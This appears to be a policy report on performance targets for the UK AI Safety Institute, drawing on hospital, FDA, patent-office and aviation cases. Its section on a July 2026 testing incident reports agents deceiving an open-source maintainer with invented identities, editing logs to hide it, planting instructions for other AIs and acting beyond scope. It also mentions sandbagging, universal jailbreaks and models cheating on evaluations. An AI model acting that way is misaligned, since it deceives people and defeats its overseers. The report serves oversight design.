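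Emergency departments had a target of dealing with each patient within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that they met it for 96% of patients, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they had spent less than four hours there. Some patients may have misremembered, but the gap is large. Some hospitals also made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival, which kept the ambulances from other emergencies.

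One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The multitask model predicts this behaviour, and a study that measures quality by deaths would not have detected the harm.

The evidence of real gains is still good for planned treatment. A hospital that reports an operation normally has to perform it, and the rise in admissions would be hard to explain if managers had only been editing lists. Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the success. Almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have willingly worked harder to shorten them. Hospitals knew the targets years in advance and could reorganise rather than look for a quick fix. They also had more money, although the result held after the researchers controlled for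 spending. The ambulance figures are less trustworthy because the services produced the numbers that decided their own ratings, and nobody checked them systematically.

National averages can also hide failures at individual hospitals. At Stafford Hospital, patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2013 that this was partly because managers had put national access targets and the hospital's finances ahead of acceptable care.

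### Drug reviews and the FDA's deadlines

An evaluation body produces judgements, so the FDA, the American drug regulator, is a closer parallel than a hospital. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the agency fees in return for decisions by agreed dates. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on these reviews that year.

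Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines for reviewing them later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. The researchers counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA requires on a label.

The FDA disputed the results and couldn't reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline is weak evidence that reviewers rushed. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later* quotes Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready."

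Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The rate near a deadline was about three times the rate for other drugs, down from nearly five times in the original study. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so reclassifying a few changes the ratio noticeably.

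The dispute continued for years. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the first study. Both sides accept that many decisions come close to the deadline. It is harder to tell whether the deadlines make drugs less safe, because nobody assigned the deadlines at random and reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them most.

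According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter's team wanted the FDA to rely more on hiring reviewers and less on deadlines. They argued that this would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. Extra staff would also have time for work that no deadline covers. But hiring costs more, and a legislature that pays for extra staff will probably want some sign that they are working faster.

### Rushing without a target

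Drug reviewers also hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays, including Lunar New Year in the Asian countries and Thanksgiving in the United States.

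Cohen and colleagues think these dates come from reviewers wanting to finish pending work before a natural break. Formal targets don't explain the dates, because the regulators have different deadlines and a yearly quota would cause a rush at the FDA in September, when its reporting year ends. The December surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved relatively few drugs before then.

Drugs approved just before these breaks had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority review. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to get a rushed December review. The researchers estimate very roughly that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure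 how many lives the drugs saved, so they don't claim that faster approval did more harm than good. Because they observed only approvals, they also couldn't see whether reviewers rushed to reject drugs.

One explanation for why rushed reviewers lean towards approval is that everyone can see the number of approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear. A regulator can therefore behave as if it had an output target, even though nobody has set one, because it cites the total when it asks for its budget.

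Inspectors' schedules can affect their work in a similar way. In a 2020 paper, Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel studied thousands of American food-safety inspections. Inspectors recorded fewer violations the longer they had spent inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They recorded more after visiting a place with poor standards. The restaurants had not become cleaner in the afternoon, so inspectors must have left some violations unrecorded. Adding a visit to each inspector's day will raise the number of inspections, but inspectors may record fewer violations at each one.

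### How long a patent examiner gets

American patent examiners provide better evidence on time pressure, because the time they get to assess an application depends on their pay grade. Each promotion cuts that time by about 10 to 15%, and examiners in the highest grade get about half as long as those in the lowest. The patent office uses these allowances to work out how many applications each examiner should finish. On average, examiners spend only 19 hours on an application.

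Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had shown that experienced examiners grant more patents, but this could have been because of their experience or because stricter examiners were more likely to leave. Comparing the same examiner before and after a promotion removes the effect of stricter examiners leaving. Experience also builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops at once on promotion, so their effects can be separated.

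Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million patent applications and found that examiners scrutinised applications less after promotion and granted more of them, and that the extra patents were of below-average quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman argue that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That figure deserves more caution than the main finding, because it assumes that doubling everyone's time would have the same kind of effect as the smaller changes in time that came with promotions. Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could affect their decisions.

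Patent examiners who run out of time tend to grant the patent, because the law presumes that an application is valid and an examiner must find a reason to reject it. With too little time to search, she may not find one. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected time pressure to produce bad patents more than wrongful rejections.

If an evaluation body has to finish a set number of evaluations, its mistakes will also mostly be missed dangers unless its reports clearly say when the team ran out of time. A team that has only three days with a model may accurately report that it found no dangerous capability, but a minister could easily read that as reassurance.

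### When targets worked

These cases suggest that a target is more likely to help when someone can check the quality of the work, when the measured task makes up most of the job, and when the figures come from someone other than the body being judged. No case fully met all three conditions.

| Target | Could others check quality? | How much of the job it measured | Who recorded the figures | Result |
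|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for planned treatment, England | Partly, through deaths | A large part, since planned treatment is about half of hospital care | Hospitals, with occasional outside checks | Shorter waits, some manipulation of lists |
| Ambulance response times, England | Poorly | Arrival time for the most urgent calls | Ambulance services | Faster reported times, many of them unreliable |
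| FDA review deadlines | Only after years of use | Speed, not accuracy | The FDA, though dates are easy to verify | Faster decisions, with a disputed cost in safety |
| Time allowances for patent examiners | Seldom, since few patents reach court | Number of applications finished | The patent office | More patents granted, of lower quality |

The best-supported condition is that the target measures most of the job. Shorter waits were a large part of what patients wanted from hospitals, so managers who pursued the target usually helped patients. A drug reviewer's deadline measures only whether she finishes on time. However, the table can't show how much each condition matters, because the cases differ in many other ways. For example, the patent office also faced nothing like the public anger about hospital waits.

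There is better evidence that the source of the figures matters. In the Gujarat trial, pollution auditors reported far more honestly under an arrangement that included independent pay and repeat readings. In England, the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood call the lack of regular checks an "audit hole" and suspect that it suited the government, which also benefited from good figures. Independent data can therefore protect the public from misleading figures that benefit ministers or managers, but only if the people who collect it don't depend on either.

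Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to manipulate. They suggested setting up an independent office to audit performance data, making random inspection visits, and keeping some details of a measure secret until afterwards. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on.

### When the harm is rare or has never happened

These conditions are much harder to meet when a body exists to prevent rare disasters. Hospitals treat thousands of patients and patent offices handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year, so researchers could detect fairly small changes in their work. A body that tries to prevent an AI model from helping someone start an epidemic will hopefully have no cases to count.

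Outcomes can mislead even when the harm is only fairly rare. Suppose that surgeons each perform 100 operations a year and that each patient has a 2% chance of dying. Each surgeon would lose two patients a year on average, but in any given year about one surgeon in seven would lose four or more through bad luck alone, and an outcome target could punish them for it. Bevan and Hood add that publishing death rates may make surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who could have the most to gain.

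When dangerous models are very rare, a good tester and a bad one may have identical records. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and two bodies test the same 30 models. One body would catch 90% of dangerous models and the other only 10%. The chance that none of the 30 is dangerous is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and in that case neither body has a dangerous model to catch or miss. A minister who rewarded a clean record would be rewarding luck, and could not tell from the record which body was better at detecting dangerous models.

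Other experts can check a test's quality before any disaster happens by repeating the test or examining its methods. But repeating it shows only whether the first team did that test well. If both teams have overlooked the same kind of danger, their agreement will make the mistake more convincing.

Measuring most of the job is probably the hardest condition to meet. An evaluation body can count the known dangers it tests for, but much of its value lies in noticing new ones, and nobody can say in advance how many it should find. The multitask model is especially relevant here because the same few experts usually do both kinds of work, so a strong target for routine tests could leave them less time to follow up odd results. However, other experts can judge whether a search for new dangers was competent even if it found nothing, so the assumption that employers can't observe this work is too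 pessimistic.

Independent figures are also scarce before anything has gone wrong. Air accident investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, and drug regulators eventually receive reports from doctors. If no model has caused a disaster of a given kind, most of the evidence comes from the evaluation body's own tests and the companies' records. Outsiders could supply some evidence, for instance by checking whether the body finds weaknesses they already know about, but this would test the body only on dangers that someone had thought of.

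A statistical alarm that works on old data can fail once the people it monitors know how it works. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended monitoring deaths at doctors' practices with a method that, when applied to old data, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood argue that Shipman, who seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, would probably have kept below a known threshold. The same system would also have cast suspicion on many innocent doctors.

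Visits can reveal problems that statistics don't. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, far too many children died after heart surgery, and some staff were distressed by what they saw. Bevan and Hood think an inspection might have exposed the problem when statistics alone did not. They also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff. An official who spends a day with an AI evaluation team and asks what worries them could learn more about a neglected danger that way than from a yearly total.

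Such conversations depend on staff feeling able to admit failure. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, drew attention to two runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. Bevan and Hood warn that under harsh targets, honest organisations like this one can learn that they will suffer for being candid. AISI disclosed the July 2026 incident in its own cyber tests. If its budget had depended on a target of no incidents, its managers would have had a strong reason to decide that some of the test runs didn't count.

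## Which performance targets suit an AI evaluation body

AISI's first key performance indicator (KPI) was its team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Hogarth (2024), the body's chair, called this its "core KPI" in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*.

This input measure made some sense at the time, because the department had started with a single AI researcher and could not test anything until it hired more. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* similarly reported that its two dozen researchers had over 165 years of combined experience, or about seven years each. But a virologist who can tell whether a model's instructions would work may add nothing to a total of frontier AI experience. Managers could also raise the total by recruiting a few veterans who do little testing, and it could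 grow every month even if the team never found a dangerous model.

### What officials have published since

Later official documents contain counts of AISI's work but no public target for it. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists 12 key indicators, including 5G coverage and the number of new start-ups worth over $1 billion, and none concerns AISI. The report describes AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator is the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. DSIT agreed a delivery plan for the year but didn't publish it, so AISI may have had targets that outsiders never saw.

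AISI's place in government helps to explain the gap. According to DSIT's accounting officer system statement (2026), a sponsor team in the department agrees the remit of each of its arm's-length bodies and monitors the body's performance. AISI isn't listed among these bodies because it was part of the department itself, where staff answered to their managers. The government has been more open about AI research elsewhere. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, tracks its AI strategy through a delivery plan that it promised to publish, a quarterly scorecard and an annual review. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which could do the same for it.

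For now, outsiders have to judge AISI by its achievements. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reflected on the year's biggest ones in *Our 2025 year in review*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that 10 other countries have set up similar bodies, partly because of AISI's success. These achievements are to AISI's credit, but they would not reveal a danger it had missed.

The American centre has also published a count of its evaluations. Its parent agency, NIST, launched a testing platform in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the platform as using exclusive data to grade AI models' performance in select areas. The platform does not grade the people who test the models.

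*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners, notes that the field has no agreed definition of a good evaluation. Ministers therefore can't simply ask for better evaluations, and any single measure they choose will capture only part of what makes an evaluation good.

### Models tested before release

The most obvious target is the share of new frontier models that a body tests before release. A share is more useful than a count because it accounts for the models the body missed. AISI's published count has also been too vague to show progress. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models, and DSIT still put the total at more than 30 in its annual report the following July. The count also includes models AISI tested only after release.

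To calculate the share, the body would compare its test records with a list of the frontier models released that year. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general capability, which leaves room for argument about whether small or specialised models belong on the list. A body could improve its share by leaving off models that are hard to test, or by testing each model for only an afternoon. An outside panel should draw up the list under a published rule, and the body should publish how many days and test runs it spent on each model.

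Even an honest share would depend partly on what others do. AISI tests models by invitation, and in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it. When Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't identify all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Outsiders therefore couldn't have worked out the share. Ministers should want to know if the share is low, but penalising AISI for models it couldn't get would be unfair.

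A target would also encourage testers to spread their effort thinly. Suppose a body can afford 1,200 runs of a test for some dangerous behaviour. It could test 12 models with 100 runs each, or four models with 300 runs each. If a model misbehaves in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean result leaves possible is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

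p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| | Testing 12 models | Testing 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per model | 100 | 300 |
| Highest rate that zero bad events leaves possible | About 3% | About 1% |
| Chance of catching a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs | 63% | 95% |

Testing more models can still be the better choice. Suppose some of the 12 models misbehave in 1% of runs, and nobody knows which models they are. The broad plan would catch 63% of these faulty models on average. The deep plan would catch 95% of the faulty models among the four it tests, but only about 32% of all the faulty models. The deep plan does better only if the testers can pick four models that include more than two-thirds of the faulty ones.

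The broad plan offers little reassurance about any one model. A minister who reads that a model made no attacks in 100 runs should also read that the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would be high for an agent that people run thousands of times a day.

These calculations also make testing look more precise than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far a result carries over to other contexts. Runs are also often not independent. The Astra test ran each of 100 scenarios five times, and five attempts at the same scenario give testers less information than attempts at five different ones.

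It is better to let testers choose the number of runs and require them to report the remaining uncertainty than to set a fixed quota for every model, which would waste computing power. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Days from access to report

A warning loses much of its value if it arrives after a model's release, so ministers will want to know how long testing takes. The body can calculate this from its access records and the date of its report. Published dates alone can mislead. The Indian Express reported that AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but the testers may have had access before the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how long they worked.

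An evaluation body under pressure to meet a deadline could record a start date later than the real one, or submit a two-page memo as its report. The most dangerous response would be to stop testing at the deadline and miss risks, much as rushed patent examiners grant bad patents.

It would be safer to set a deadline for warnings but not for the full report. Testers could have two working days after confirming a serious danger to tell the developer and the minister. If a model is about to be released before testing is complete, the body could send its findings so far and state which tests remain. Managers might delay confirming a danger to postpone the deadline, so an auditor should compare the date of confirmation with the test logs.

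### Sensitivity on planted hazards

Because there is no full list of real hazards, an outside team can plant some of its own. For example, it could weaken one of a model's safeguards or train the model to hide a dangerous skill. It would then give the testers a mix of altered and normal models and count how many of the planted hazards they found.

In 2015, for example, leaked results showed that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that counting the passengers screened would not have revealed.

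In December 2025 AISI published the results of a similar exercise, an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A yearly exercise could test whole evaluations in the same way, by checking whether a team would notice the hazard with its usual time and tools.

Suppose the testers find 17 of 20 planted hazards, a measured sensitivity of 85%. With so few hazards, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 95%, using Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula. If a minister set a target of 90%, the testers would need to find 18 of the 20. A team that really detects 90% of such hazards would miss that target by chance about one year in three, while a team that detects only 75% would meet it about one year in eleven. To narrow the interval to about five percentage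 points either side, the outside team would have to plant around 200 hazards, which would be very expensive.

A yearly pass mark would therefore reward luck. The body could combine several years' results, but its methods and the models it tests would have changed over that time.

Testers could score 100% by declaring every model dangerous, so the results should include how often they wrongly flagged a normal model. They might also learn to recognise altered models, so the outside team would have to keep changing how it alters them. That team shouldn't depend on the body for money, because it could plant easy hazards to please its client. Another country's institute might be a good choice. Even a well-run exercise will probably overstate how well testers detect real hazards, because people can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

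### Agreement when another team repeats the test

Having a second team repeat a test checks whether the first result depended on a mistake or on the first team's habits. The second team would need the same model version, access and question, but it shouldn't see the first team's answer. The evaluation body could measure the share of main conclusions on which the teams agree, or the difference between their results.

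Some disagreement between test results is normal. If two teams each run a test 100 times on a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs, their results will often differ by several percentage points, and could plausibly differ by eight, by chance alone. AISI's two tests of Astra differed by much more, at 12% and 29%, because the second simulation was more realistic, so a low agreement score would have reflected better testing.

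A target for agreement would encourage the teams to copy each other's methods or to repeat only easy tests. Joint work is better used to study problems with the test methods, which the network of institutes focused on more than the models' scores in a 2025 exercise on testing AI agents. Singapore led the exercise's work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

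The target should therefore be the number of tests that are repeated, with an outsider choosing them at random. The body would publish and explain any disagreements between results. It could reduce the cost by having a second team regrade some existing transcripts, which would catch errors in grading but not in test design.

### Accuracy of stated forecasts

The UK government founded AISI partly so that Britain and the world would not be "caught off guard" by AI progress. A direct way to check this would be to ask testers to forecast what models will be able to do, then compare the forecasts with what happens. AISI has been usefully surprised at least once, when recent models improved faster at hacking tasks than expected from its earlier trends.

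A forecast needs a probability and a date, such as an 80% chance that by June some model will complete a given simulated attack. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

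The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states f, her expected score is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

This is lowest when f equals q, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by moving her forecast toward the middle. But she can still improve her average by choosing easy questions. Outsiders should therefore write the questions, and the body should compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the latest trend continues.

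The forecasting questions should be about what models can do. If AISI instead forecasts a wave of attacks on hospitals and the government prevents it, a useful warning would score as a bad forecast. The average score from 20 forecasts a year will also be noisy, so ministers would learn more from examining the worst misses.

### Capability missed through weak elicitation

A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a success proves the model has a capability, at least in that setting, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

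Retesting can reveal some of the shortfall, though nobody can measure all of it. Suppose a body reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and three months later another team gets the same model to solve 45. The first report understated the model's success rate by at least 15 percentage points. This could easily happen, because AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers need to let recent models process large amounts of text to understand the models' hacking abilities. AISI also found that raising the limit on computing can change how fast the most advanced models seem to improve, so a low limit could mislead a government about the trend as well as about one model.

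A body could keep its measured shortfall at zero by never retesting models. To prevent this, outsiders could choose which models to retest, and the government could pay a bounty to anyone who elicits much more capability from a model than the official report recorded. Whoever judges the results would have to read the transcripts, because a higher score isn't always a better measure of skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

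This measure can also conflict with safety, because testers who want to see everything a model can do have reasons to remove its filters, give it more time and let it use the internet. AISI's testers had removed filters and allowed internet access in the tests that went wrong in July. A strong target for elicitation would therefore need an equally strong check on containment.

### Faults that developers fix

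A natural measure of AISI's private reports to developers is the share of serious reported faults that developers fix before release or within a set number of days. AISI would record each fault, when it told the developer, and the result of attacking the system again.

That second attack matters most because a company can block the exact prompt AISI used without fixing the underlying weakness. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, even against the best-defended systems. Blocking one of these prompts would be weak evidence that a company had dealt with the technique. Some protections also fail later. In October AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight biology models was effective, but that people might be able to undo it by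 training the models further.

A body could raise the share of its reported faults that get fixed by reporting trivial ones or by splitting one fault into five. It might also avoid reporting a fault that it expects the company to ignore. An outside reviewer could check how the body grades severity and count faults with the same cause as one.

But the share of flaws that developers fix is a poor target for the body alone, because the body doesn't do the repairs. It does control how promptly it attacks again after a company reports a fix, and it could have a target for that.

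### Use of findings in decisions

Testing is wasted if nobody uses the results, but officials can easily claim that a report informed their thinking. A stricter measure of use is the share of findings to which a named decision-maker replied, stating the action taken or the reason for taking none. The recipients would keep the record and publish it where security allowed. This would make it harder for the evaluation body to count every favourable mention as a success.

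The reply rate could badly damage testing if ministers used it to reward testers, because testers would learn to produce findings that ministers like. A report that supports an existing policy is much easier to act on than one that calls for delaying a popular product. Ministers may also ignore a sound warning or act on a mistaken one. The reply rate therefore reflects the minister's conduct more than the tester's work, and it would probably be more useful to Parliament than to AISI's managers.

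### Safety of the body's own testing

An evaluation body can also cause the harm it exists to prevent, and AISI's tests in July 2026 came close to doing so. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the team ran seven models on a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, and on an existing one to compare the two. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 took 17 actions outside the scope of the exercise and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

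The worst behaviour came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

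AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. Mistakes in some prompts had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act over the internet. AISI also accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

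AISI had anticipated some of the danger. In August 2025, its paper *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned that testing agents without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

The incident shows why response time is better measured from the first harmful action than from the alert. AISI responded quickly to the alert, stopping all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the behaviour only when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people whom the agents targeted would care about the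 whole time from the first harmful action to the shutdown.

A target of zero incidents would be a mistake even if no body ever hid one, because a low count is weak evidence of safety. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. By the formula behind the rule of three, after nine runs without an unsanctioned action, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. No one can reliably compare AISI's record with those of companies either, because Britain has no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, as the Society for Computers & Law notes in its account of the business committee's findings.

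After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It promised to make staff justify internet access each time, use live monitoring to flag or block actions outside the task, and add checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most evaluations, though some security work remained.

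These changes suggest a more useful target, the share of runs with internet access that live monitoring covers. An outside security team could check that the monitoring works by staging harmless breaches. The team should also read a random sample of transcripts, because a body could otherwise make its record look better by defining what the task allowed more broadly. AISI has said it intends to work with METR on an independent review of the July incident, and it could make such reviews routine.

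### A proposed scorecard

The scorecard below is this report's own synthesis, not an official scheme. It sets targets only for work that the body controls and outsiders can check. The target levels are rough judgements, and a minister should expect to change them after a trial year.

| Target | Level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer and the minister about a confirmed serious danger | Within two working days | Auditor, using test logs |
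| State the access, number of runs, computing limits and remaining uncertainty | Every report | Auditor |
| Have another team repeat tests chosen at random | One test in five | The other team |
| Hold an exercise with planted hazards and publish the results | Once a year | The team that plants them |
| Attack a serious fault again after the developer reports a fix | Within 30 days | Auditor, using retest records |
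| Monitor tests with internet access as they run | Every run | Outside security team |

Ministers should see the next set of figures and ask about any sudden change, but they shouldn't tie budgets or careers to them.

| Figure to monitor | Why it would make a bad target |
|---|---|
| Share of frontier models tested before release | Developers and foreign governments can withhold models |
| Sensitivity and false alarms on planted hazards | Luck has a large effect on small samples |
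| Disagreement between repeated tests | Teams could agree by copying each other |
| Accuracy of forecasts | A few questions a year give a noisy score |
| Capability missed in the first test | Testers could avoid looking again or take unsafe risks |
| Share of serious faults fixed | Developers make the repairs |
| Replies from decision-makers | Testers could write what ministers want to hear |
| Incidents, near misses and hours from first harmful action to shutdown | Staff could hide or reclassify them |

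The scorecard has no target for discovering unfamiliar hazards. The body should protect that work by giving some researchers time for it and exempting them from the routine targets. Outside experts could review the work once a year.

The auditor shouldn't work for AISI or the Cabinet Office, since both would benefit from good figures. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, is the obvious candidate. It would need security clearances and some technical help to read the test logs.

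## How testers, developers and regulators can pursue joint objectives

It would be unfair to hold AISI solely responsible for the share of faults that get fixed, because developers make the repairs and only a regulator could hold a model back in the meantime. But if nobody is responsible for that share, each organisation can do its own job adequately while dangerous faults still reach the public. A joint objective would make the tester, the developer and the regulator all responsible for it.

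### What makes an objective joint

A shared objective needs a measure, a date and a list of who will do what. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models. Governments also said they would share results with other countries where relevant and work towards shared standards "in due course", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. That promise had no measure, date or list of responsibilities, so nobody could be shown to have broken it.

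Testers, developers and regulators have a joint objective when they accept one measure of success and each has a named contribution to make. They must also pool enough data to see whether the measure is improving and why, and each must lose something if it doesn't do its part.

When parties share the gains from a joint objective, each may do too little to achieve it, a problem that Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. Suppose a developer could spend £1 million on extra checks that would save the developer, the tester and the regulator £2 million between them. If they split the saving equally, the developer would spend £1 million to gain about £670,000, so it doesn't run the checks, although the three together would be better off. The tester and the regulator have the same incentive to leave the work to someone else. It is therefore safer to penalise each party for failing in its own duty, and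 to use the joint figure to check whether those duties are the right ones.

Testers, developers and regulators all want fewer serious incidents. They also want comparable tests, which would spare developers from repeating similar work for every government and help regulators treat companies alike. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols.

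Testers, developers and regulators disagree about release dates, disclosure and cost. An extra week of testing may reveal a danger, but it gives a rival a week's lead. A safeguard that makes a model refuse more harmless requests loses the developer customers but does not hurt the tester. On disclosure, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists some long delays in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The writer's company sells security services, but the dates are easy to check.

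Joint objectives suit goals the parties agree on. Trying to settle release dates by consensus would favour the developer, which can release the model during the talks. A law or an access agreement has to settle matters such as release dates beforehand.

### The airline safety team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is probably the best-known example of an industry and its regulator pursuing a numerical safety goal together. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of reducing the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes how CAST pursued this goal.

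The members included the FAA, NASA, the Defense Department, Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, and unions representing pilots and air traffic controllers. Government and industry each supplied one co-chair. Every member sent a senior official who could commit their organisation to specific actions. Membership was voluntary and decisions needed consensus, but the team expected every member to support a decision once it was made.

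CAST began by agreeing on a baseline, the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of 1987 to 1996. A ten-year baseline was sensible because the 30 months that prompted the goal were unusually bad, and a return to ordinary luck would have looked like progress against those months alone.

It then tackled the three kinds of accident that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. One team traced the chain of events in ten well-documented accidents of this kind and produced 106 possible remedies, scoring each for its likely effectiveness. Another team then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, acceptable to the public and achievable without a lengthy regulatory process. This left eight projects, each with a plan stating who would do what, by when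 and at what cost. By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects across all types of accident.

A permanent measurement team tracked the effect. It weighted each past accident by severity and estimated how much of that accident's risk each project would remove. Suppose there were only two past accidents, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and a new warning device would remove 80% of the risk of the first and 20% of the second. The device would remove (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or 60%, of the total risk. If airlines had fitted it to half their aircraft, the team could count a reduction of roughly 30%. Members could therefore see progress without waiting years for enough crashes to compare. An AI evaluation body also needs a way to measure progress before many accidents have happened.

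Companies shared sensitive data because CAST could not pass it on without the owner's consent. Members could also speak frankly and expect the others to keep their opinions confidential. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the analysis on trust.

### How much credit the team deserves

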